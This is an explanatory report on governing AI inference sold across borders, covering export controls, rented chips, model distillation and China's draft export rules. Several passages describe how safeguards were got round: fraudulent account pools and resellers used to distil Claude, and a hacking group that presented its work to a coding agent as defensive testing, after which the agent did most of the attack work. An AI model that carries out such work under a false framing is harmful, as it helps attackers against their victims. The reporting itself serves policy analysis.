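# Governing AI inference sold across borders

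## What crosses the border when AI is used remotely

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce outputs such as an answer, a translation or a piece of code. The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who holds them and has enough computing power can run it. Most users have neither, so they send requests to a provider that runs the model on its own machines. They usually do this through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. In this arrangement, called remote inference, the user and the machines are often in different countries.

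Most countries lack the data centres to run the strongest models. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an organisation in one of these countries typically chooses between a limited model on ordinary servers and a foreign provider's API. Governments on the supplying side are concerned about who gets access. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, using rules written for goods, software and technical information that move from one place to another. In remote inference the chips and weights do not move, so a company that cannot lawfully buy a chip can sometimes rent one by the hour, and a user who could never obtain a model's weights can still query the model.

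### One request

In the autumn of 2026, a host in Addis Ababa sold goods by livestream to shoppers in New York, speaking lines that a language model produced in a machine room in Xiamen, more than 8,000 kilometres from the studio. Huang (2026) reported in *China's 'token going global' is helping African livestreamers reach American shoppers*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that the project used more than ten billion tokens within a week of going live. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers bill by them.

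Each exchange usually sends little data across the border. Anthropic's *Data residency*, a page of instructions for programmers, shows a complete sample request, which contains a key that identifies the customer's account, the name of the model, a limit of 1,024 tokens on the answer, a setting for where the inference should run, and one sentence asking for a summary of a document. The answer comes back as text with a short usage record, which in the sample shows 25 tokens in, 150 tokens out and inference in the United States. The request also carries anything the customer pastes into it, which may include contracts or patient files. Data-localization rules, which keep data in a country or limit its transfer abroad, concern this pasted material.

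Money crosses the border in the opposite direction to the model's output. Huxiu's *当中国AI企业开始向海外卖Token 新生意如何跑通?* (2026) describes a contract under which an unnamed foreign company will buy at least $200 million of tokens in a year from a subsidiary of Runjian, a listed Chinese firm. The buyer pays monthly in renminbi for what it has used, and pays the difference if the year's total falls below the minimum. Runjian warned investors that such business was still a small share of its revenue and that the contract might not be fulfilled. The models and processors remain in China. China Daily's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026) treats such sales as a new kind of Chinese export, alongside toys and solar panels.

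By default, the provider decides where the model runs, which may not be the country where the customer is. Anthropic may run a request in any country where it has capacity unless the customer restricts it to the United States, which on current models costs 1.1 times the standard price. OpenAI lets eligible organisations keep both processing and stored data within a chosen region, according to its *Data residency for ChatGPT*. So a French company may be using an American model on machines in a third country, and may learn which country only afterwards, if at all.

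### Four arrangements

A regulator would have to know whose model the studio in Addis Ababa was using, and whose machines it ran on, to tell whether anyone could have cut the studio off. Remote AI reaches foreign customers in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who knows the user | Who holds the weights | Which governments have a hold, and on whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model API: a developer serves its own unpublished model | The developer | The developer | The developer's home government, on the developer; the country where the machines stand, on the machines |
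| Compute rental: a customer rents processors and runs its own model | The data-centre operator knows the tenant; only the tenant knows who uses its model | The tenant, with a copy on the rented machines | The host country, on the operator; the tenant's government, on the tenant; the United States, on chips subject to its rules |
| Open-weight hosting: a third party runs a model whose weights are public | The host | Anyone who has downloaded them | The host's government, on the host |
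| Resale: an intermediary sells on access to another company's model | The reseller; the provider sees the reseller's account | The provider, or a partner authorised to run the model | The provider's government, on the provider; the reseller's government, on the reseller |

The customer's government always has jurisdiction over the customer and can try to block the traffic, but it cannot make a foreign provider serve anyone.

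A closed-model API gives a government the most control, because one company holds the weights, runs the model and manages the accounts. The company can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. But its knowledge of its customers is limited. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two models. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, and it switched both models off for everybody (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

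In compute rental, also known as infrastructure as a service, the customer sends its own model weights, code and data across the border to foreign machines, and the results come back. The operator knows who signed the contract and how many processors they took, but it need not see any prompts. The United States can regulate this business abroad, in a Malaysian data centre for example, because it controls exports of the chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of these controls, requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows they are bound for a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. The companies covered are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5,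 the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. An operator that already has the chips and later takes on such a customer also needs a licence.

Developers and governments have much less control over remote use when a model's weights are open. The developer has published the weights, so it cannot control who runs them or see what users ask. The host knows its customers about as well as the operator of a closed-model API does, and its government can order it to drop them. But those customers can then switch to a host in another country or run a model themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of these models on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can see the use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, concludes that a regime aimed only at the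 largest cloud companies would leave this kind of use ungoverned.

Resale can be orderly, as when Amazon and Google sell Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, platforms they operate with their own regional prices and their own ways of fixing where inference runs. The partner then has the direct relationship with the customer, so a duty to check customers is useful only if it applies to the partner. There is also a grey market. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes middlemen who advertise openly and operate between Chinese users and American model providers. The provider receives the text of the request but attributes it to the wrong person.

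### How an export control works

An export licence is official permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. The American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and BIS's *Part 732* sets out the order in which an exporter works through them. The exporter first checks whether the item is subject to the EAR. Most publicly available software and technology is not, which is one reason published weights are so hard to control. The exporter then classifies the item. Its entry on the Commerce Control List gives BIS's reasons for controlling it, and a country chart shows which destinations require a licence for those reasons. Next, the exporter considers who will receive the item and what they will do with it. Prohibitions based on the recipient or use can apply even to items that are not on the list. If any step shows that a licence is required, the exporter looks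 for an exception and, if there is none, applies for a licence.

Take a shipment of advanced AI chips to Malaysia in December 2026.

- Item: the chips have a classification of their own, 3A090.
- Destination: Malaysia is one of five countries, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, that BIS singled out in November for the risk that chips will be diverted. The exporter needs a licence unless the buyer belongs to a US-headquartered group and the exporter meets certain reporting conditions.
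- End user: if the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese, the exporter needs a licence wherever the buyer is located. That requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS spelled it out again in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).
- End use: if the exporter knows that the buyer will rent the chips' power in volume to Chinese companies, the November rule applies as well.

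Customs officers can check a shipment's destination at the dock, but a smuggler can evade restrictions on destination by shipping to a neighboring country. Rules about end users and end uses prevent this, but they depend on what the exporter knows or bothers to find out.

Export control was built for discrete shipments, in the sense that all four questions can be answered on the day a shipment leaves. The legal definition of an export follows the same model. Leaving aside a special case for spacecraft, BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as either an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it, which is called a "deemed export".

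The same questions are harder to answer for a hosted model. Neither the chips nor the weights have moved, so it is unclear what the item is. Hoefer lists the candidates as the weights, the act of inference and the capability itself, and observes that regulations that cover sending a file are awkward to apply to a model that replies in real time. The destination may change from one request to the next, the end user is an account, and the end use depends on the next prompt. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), foreign remote access to American software services had not generally counted as an export before June 2026. Weights also no longer have their own classification. BIS created one in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced. The November rule removed that classification, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS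 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Export law fits hosted models poorly, but access to them is easier to control in practice than the use of a chip. Export law clearly covers a chip at the border but is weak afterwards, and once the chip has been sold, the seller has little idea what becomes of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that chip controls depend on verifying the end user and end use after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries and keeping restricted parties from getting the same computing power through the cloud, and that the controls do not themselves provide the means to do any of this. The November rule has since added a legal requirement on cloud access, though it still relies on data centres and chip sellers to investigate their customers. The provider of a hosted model handles every request and can stop serving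 a customer at any time, so it already has the means of enforcement, even though the law is unclear.

### The same sale in trade law

Restricting remote inference also restricts trade in services, on which most of the world's trading nations have made commitments under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization treaty in force since 1995. WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013) lists the treaty's four modes of supply, which depend on where the supplier and customer are when the service is provided. In mode 1 the service crosses the border and nobody travels, as when users receive medical advice from abroad over a telecommunications network. In mode 2 the customer goes to the supplier's country, as a tourist or patient does. In mode 3 a foreign company supplies the service through a local branch or subsidiary, and in mode 4 a foreign worker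 comes to do the job in person. International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* illustrates mode 1 with an American architect who sends plans to a client in Singapore. An American company that sends a model's answers to that client appears to be doing the same thing. If it sold from a Singapore subsidiary with its own servers, the sale would look like mode 3, and different commitments could apply because governments make them mode by mode.

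### Two risks

Governments that restrict this trade have two fears, and they often voice them together.

One risk is remote misuse, in which someone abroad uses a model's dangerous ability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, without possessing the model. The volume of use is a poor measure of this risk because a single session might be enough. The risk depends on what the model can do, what the provider allows it to answer and who is asking. Suitable controls are therefore limits on particular capabilities, safeguards on the model and checks on accounts, and responsibility for them falls mostly on whoever hosts the model.

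The other is rival development, in which a competing country's companies use rented computing power to build and run their own advanced models. No single output need be harmful. The threat depends almost entirely on the amount of computing power used, which is why the November rule has a numerical threshold. Morrison Foerster give it as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power that BIS adds up across a data centre or a group of linked ones. BIS also exempted the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies, saying that they do not pose the same threat. When it announced the rule, BIS (2026) said the aim was to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

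Controls on access to models and controls on rented chips cannot replace each other. A prompt filter does not affect a tenant who runs its own model on rented chips, and a threshold based on the number of processors does not catch a customer who sends a few hundred requests to someone else's model. Customer checks are relatively manageable when the customers are large, identifiable firms that commit to long computing jobs. They are harder at the inference stage, where, Ansari notes, a provider receives large numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software.

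The separation is not perfect. BIS justifies its rule partly by what a rival would do with its own models, including weapons development and cyber-espionage, so the eventual harms overlap. The rule also covers both training and running models. And through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, ordinary use of a closed-model API can help a rival develop its own models without rented chips.

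## How remote supply gets round controls on chips and weights

Remote supply can give a restricted company most of what it would get from owning advanced chips or a leading model's weights. Renting the chips in a third country is almost as good as owning them. Querying a closed model through its API is as good as having the weights if the company only wants answers, but it is a poor substitute if the company wants secrecy, a guaranteed supply or the freedom to change the model. Distilling the closed model gives the company weights of its own, but the resulting model will usually be worse than the original.

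| What the user has | How long it lasts | Who can watch | What the user can train or change | What is left after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own chips and weights | As long as the hardware works | Nobody outside | Anything | Everything except repairs and newer chips |
| Rented chips | Until the lease ends | The operator knows the tenant and the amount of computing power, but need not see the work | Anything | Any weights the tenant has copied out |
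| A closed model by API | Until the provider closes the account or withdraws the model | The provider, and any reseller, can read each request | Nothing, beyond whatever tuning the provider offers | Saved answers |
| A distilled model | Indefinitely, once trained | The provider can see the answers being collected, but not the later use | Anything, from a weaker starting point | The whole model, though the user can no longer refresh it |

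### Renting the chips

A developer can train a model on rented chips just as it would on its own and copy the finished weights home, so it keeps the model even if the operator ends the lease. Many ordinary developers build and run advanced systems on rented clusters without importing a chip, as Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

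Renting has drawbacks. Tang and Tran note that owning can be cheaper and more predictable, and leaves a company less exposed to a change of policy. A company that rents also has to put its weights on someone else's machines, in a country whose government might order the operator to hand the weights over. A company with no lawful way to buy the chips will probably accept these drawbacks. It may even get better hardware by renting. Since January 2026 the United States has considered licences to sell China the H200, an older Nvidia chip, on a case-by-case basis. It has not extended this to Blackwell, the more advanced generation, so a Chinese company that wants Blackwell chips has to rent them abroad or buy smuggled ones.

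In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, had gained the use of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware. The newspaper traced the chips from Nvidia to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, which sold 32 racks of servers to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for around $100 million. PC Gamer, retelling the same investigation, adds that Indosat bought the servers after securing INF Tech as a customer. Indosat was therefore financing a cluster that INF Tech could rent but could not have bought, rather than renting out spare capacity.

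Lawyers considered the arrangement entirely legal. The American rules then in force depended on where the chips were going and who was buying them, and these were sold to a telecoms company in Indonesia. Aivres was the awkward link, because a third of its parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. PC Gamer says the chips went to China, whereas Tom's Hardware places them in Jakarta. PC Gamer's slip is easy to make, because the chips' location hardly mattered for INF Tech's purposes.

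Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a far larger and much less clear case. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, it imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, more than half of them Blackwells, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online. That is nearly sixty times as many chips as in INF Tech's cluster. By comparison, Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s in total.

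The company faces two separate suspicions. The first, reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026), is that it sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. American rules allowed this at the time, provided the chips stayed outside China. The second is that it smuggled chips into China, which would be a crime. Both cannot be true of the same chip at the same time, because a chip in China cannot also be rented out from Malaysia.

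The evidence for smuggling is circumstantial so far:

- The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that American inspectors found Nvidia products ordered by Megaspeed still in their boxes at a Malaysian technology park. Boxed chips compute nothing for anyone, though they may only have been awaiting installation.
- A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton, summarising a report on the company, mentions near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore. It puts Megaspeed's purchases at almost two percent of its American supplier's worldwide data-centre sales for a year.
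- Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, a digest of the story.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in person in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. On 23 November 2026 BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive American technology. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred.

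Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore's prime minister said the authorities had questioned the company's former chief executive and released her because they found no basis for prosecution, but were still investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law (AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026)).

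The lesson about renting is much the same whether or not Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. If it did, its rental business was partly a cover. If it did not, then Megaspeed, a single intermediary spun off from a Chinese gaming company, lawfully assembled more than a hundred thousand advanced chips in places where Chinese customers could lawfully rent them.

### Querying a closed model

Unlike someone who only has chips, an API customer can use the strongest commercial models and move to new versions as soon as the developer releases them. But it cannot run the model offline or examine how it works, and if the provider offers tuning, the tuned model normally stays on the provider's machines. Access can also end without warning, as it did in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone, including lawful customers.

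Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Chinese companies have used it anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial proxy services that resell access through large pools of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 of these accounts at once.

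Some of this use was ordinary customer use. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. They say that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to write, analyse and refine code in its own software work. Other companies apparently went further and passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Those customers would have thought they were using a Chinese model.

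A customer who buys through a middleman lets the middleman see the text. ClawBeat also mentions Chinese labs buying transcripts of users' conversations from resellers, so somebody who pastes a confidential contract into a cheap resold account may be contributing to a lab's training data. A covert customer may also get unreliable answers, because the three agencies advise American companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect that a customer is distilling.

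How well an API replaces the weights depends on the user. A software company that wants help with code loses very little while its access lasts. A weapons laboratory would lose a good deal, because the foreign company running the model could read its questions and stop answering them.

### Training on the answers

Distillation uses a strong model, the teacher, to improve another, the student, which its developer has already trained to a reasonable level. In the simplest version, the developer sends the teacher many prompts in one area, such as programming, keeps the good answers and trains the student to produce answers like them. Worked solutions are more useful than bare results because the student can learn the steps. In another version, the teacher sets tasks or marks the student's attempts at them, and the student learns from the marks. AI companies routinely distil their own models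 to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of training their models on Claude's answers, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, mainly on programming and the use of software tools, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, on similar subjects and image analysis. DeepSeek's share was only about 150,000, but its requests were well chosen. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade work against a marking scheme, and suggest harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions, presumably so that DeepSeek's model would learn to steer users away from censored topics.

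Anthropic based these attributions on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, before the lab had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

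In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet, and in September it attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives totals for five of them. Those totals cover different periods, so the daily averages calculated from them here make a fairer comparison.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
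|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about eighty times everything Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Either the practice grew very quickly, Anthropic became much better at spotting it, or both.

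The American agencies' advisory widened the accusation to other companies' models. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi-K2 model on data from GPT-4o and Kimi-K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. The agencies asked American companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use, degrade their answers to suspected distillers, and share what they find. They described the routes the labs used as violations of the American companies' terms of use, which is a matter of contract, and did not call the practice an export offence.

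In the advisory, the agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. DeepSeek could have used them for later updates, but not to train the original models. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's alleged sources. OpenAI has published that model's weights, so anyone can run it privately, and checks on API accounts would not reveal this.

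EconoTimes reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to kick away the ladder. He is right that the technique is common, and Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where theft ends and standard practice begins. But this does not answer the specific charge, which concerns false accounts and access from places where Anthropic does not sell. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it competes with these labs, campaigns for export controls and holds most of the evidence.

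The number of answers the labs collected is easier to establish than how much their models' abilities improved as a result. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and say it makes development faster and cheaper. They consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the data. Anthropic claims only that the labs' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic supports its claim with the most useful experiment, which would compare the same student model trained with and without the teacher model's answers.

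The weaker claim seems closer to the truth. Developers usually train a large model first on trillions of tokens of general text. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded a thousand tokens, the total would be about 150 billion, far too few to replace this first stage. But that is a lot for the later stage, in which a developer teaches a model to program or carry out long tasks, the skills the labs were after. A student model also learns mostly what its developer thought to ask about. Anthropic itself argues that distillation on this scale still requires access to advanced chips. That makes renting and distilling complementary, since a lab can collect answers from one American company's model and train on them using another's hardware.

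The student model may not acquire the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic expects distilled models to lack those that stop the original from helping with, say, a biological weapon. A government worried about misuse therefore has reason to care even about a student that is much less capable than its teacher.

Newer defences may be a better test of how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. In October 2026 Anthropic said that, in early results, its safeguards had cut both the data distillers could collect and the reasoning they extracted by 90% to 99%. Fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests were at risk of being blocked, according to EconoTimes. If distillation is central to the Chinese labs' work, the safeguards hold and other American companies match them, the labs' next models should fall noticeably further behind, but two months is too short a time to tell.

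### Dependence and visibility

Some people who accept all this still think it is better to let restricted users rent chips. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips has less reason to buy Chinese ones, and the supplier can monitor the company's use and cut it off, neither of which is possible with a smuggled chip. Nvidia has presented renting to Chinese companies abroad as part of a strategy to keep the United States ahead in AI. Tang and Tran see some merit in the visibility argument, since cloud companies already meter their customers for billing and can in principle reduce or withdraw access at any time.

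The company that meters the computing may not be American. Indosat could see how much computing power INF Tech used and could have cut it off. Nvidia had sold the chips to a server maker and had no such control. With Megaspeed, Nvidia relied on inspections, which missed tens of thousands of chips if Bloomberg's figures are right. A tenant can also split a job among several operators so that each sees only part of it. Members of Tang and Tran's working group estimated that if a developer could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, regulators might have to set their thresholds ten times lower to catch it, which would mean monitoring many more innocent customers.

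Cutting off a rental customer has been slow as well. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, but BIS took another 17 months to add the company to the Entity List. Both measures restrict new purchases but leave chips already delivered in place. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether BIS had worded the listing to cover chips made outside the United States. BIS insists that the listing covers them. The November 2026 rule and the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, are attempts to give the government more control over the renting itself.

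The claim about dependence is harder to test, because nobody knows what INF Tech would have done without the chips in Jakarta. The nearest evidence comes from chip sales. Tang and Tran find that permission to buy H200s does not appear to have weakened China's effort to replace American chips. Beijing has reportedly allowed some imports only if the buyer also buys Chinese chips. If Chinese companies treat purchased American chips as a stopgap, they may well treat rented ones the same way. But Tang and Tran expect a ban on renting to push some customers towards smuggled hardware or non-American clouds, and think that closer monitoring could encourage China to rely on its own computing power. The United States would then have even less influence over those customers.

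The argument is much stronger for closed models. Anthropic could read the requests, link some of them to named researchers and watch MiniMax prepare a model before its release. Anthropic would have seen none of this if MiniMax had been running a stolen copy of Claude on its own machines. Anthropic's October safeguards also suggest that a provider can reduce what a hostile customer gets without closing the service to everyone else. But MiniMax had already completed its 13 million exchanges by the time Anthropic published its findings, and a provider cannot take back answers that a customer has saved.

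## Deciding which capabilities to restrict, and for whom

Before anyone uses a model, a government that wants to restrict it has to decide which of its abilities are too dangerous to sell, and to whom. Most remote inference, such as writing a livestream sales script, is not worth restricting. The hard cases are abilities that attackers and defenders both want. A model that can turn a flaw in a web browser into a working attack is useful to a foreign intelligence service, and just as useful to the browser's maker, which wants to fix the flaw first.

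Whether to restrict a capability depends on how much extra harm a hostile user could do with it, compared with what everyone else would lose without it. The extra harm may be small if anyone can download another model that does the same job. In that case, the provider would lose honest customers and only briefly delay an attacker.

A government worried about rival development has to weigh what the customer could build with the answers instead.

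### What should trigger a restriction

A restriction has to specify which facts about a model or its use cause it to apply. Governments and providers have mainly considered the model's computing power or size, its performance on dangerous tasks, and the content of users' requests.

Computing power and size have the great advantage that the developer knows them before release. China's October 2026 draft export controls use both, with thresholds of 10^26 operations of training compute and 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). The two thresholds can give very different results. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token of training text:

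training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens

A model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token would reach 10^26 operations after about 8 trillion tokens. But many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A model of the same size that used 50 billion per token would need about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, so it would meet the size threshold long before the compute threshold.

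Neither number measures how dangerous a model is. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, published in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, points out that DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the Chinese threshold, and still ranks among the world's ten best models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, but it completed no software exploits in the tests described below. Developers can also use distillation to pass some of a large model's skills to one small enough to escape the rule.

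Testing the model for dangerous abilities is more direct. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government plans to use benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models" with heightened cybersecurity risks. But the results depend a lot on how the model is tested. Attackers combine a model with hacking tools and software that keeps it working through a long task, and *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, likewise thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it makes no special effort to get the best performance out of them. But AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, which makes attacks on them easier than real ones.

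A performance threshold also goes out of date. Suppose a government had decided in early 2026 to restrict any model that could get halfway through AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. By July, Kimi K3 would have met that threshold, and its developer was about to give the weights away.

The content of a request is the most precise trigger for a restriction, since it lets a provider refuse an attacker and serve a translator with the same model. But people lie about what they are doing. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about thirty companies and government bodies, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. As *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts, the operators told Anthropic's coding agent that the work was defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords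 and sorting the stolen data. The group broke into a small number of its targets. A filter strict enough to stop all this would also stop many genuine security testers, whose requests look the same.

A request filter also stops being effective once a model's weights are published. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, so the testers asked again a few times. Someone running the model privately can go further and train it not to refuse.

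The triggers are more useful in combination. A government can use size or training compute to choose which models to test, then use the test results to identify which requests a provider ought to watch. No trigger alone is a good reason to cut off a whole country.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published their draft on 16 October 2026. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. A company may apply for a licence to export a restricted technology, but nobody may export a prohibited one.

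Rong gives the main tests for models and for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence.

| Technology | What brings it under the draft | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | At least 10^26 operations of training compute, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models | Restricted |
| Model offered as a service after training on "important data" | The data, whatever the model's size | Restricted |
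| Model offered as a service after training on "core data", a more sensitive class | The data, whatever the model's size | Prohibited |
| Agent technology | For example, breaking a task into at least 20 steps, or coordinating at least 60 agents, or using at least 200 outside tools, with minimum success rates for each | Restricted |
| High-performance agent mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | The performance and the use together | Prohibited |

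Unlike a fixed threshold, the top-ten test moves as models improve. But there will always be ten models in the top ten, however harmless or dangerous they are, and a model can drop out of the rule simply because a competitor has released a better one. The test makes more sense as a way to protect an industry's lead than as a measure of risk. In the agent tests, a figure such as 90% accuracy in choosing tools depends on which tasks the developer sets, and exporters decide for themselves under the interim rules whether their technology falls within the list, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

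For foreign users, the exemptions matter more than the thresholds. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote a ministry spokesperson as saying that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Serving a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or subscription software does not count as such a transfer, nor does providing lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. A company does need a licence to install the model on machines abroad, although the ministry would grant one automatically in lower-risk cases such as deployment on the company's own overseas cloud.

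So the model in Xiamen could go on writing sales patter for the studio in Addis Ababa even if it had 3 trillion parameters, but the developer would need permission to put the same model on an Ethiopian company's servers. The exemption is limited to restricted models, since the ministry's statement does not mention prohibited ones.

The draft is surprisingly lenient about publishing weights. It does not cover models that are already open, and Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that future open releases would qualify for automatic licences. A Chinese developer might therefore face a full licence review before installing a closed model for one foreign customer, but get quick approval to release the model's weights to everyone. Of the three models that Rong lists as exceeding 2 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have open versions, so the draft mostly affects the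 third, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

This would make more sense as a way to stop foreign companies from buying Chinese technology than as a way to prevent misuse, though the ministry cites misuse as one of its reasons and would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code. Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI agent company that started in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, a brief from July, also describes officials asking AI companies how to keep top start-ups out of Western hands.

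Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed, since June. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and the October draft is far closer to simple registration. The draft also offers easier terms for some exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the restrictions depend on the recipient as well as the technology.

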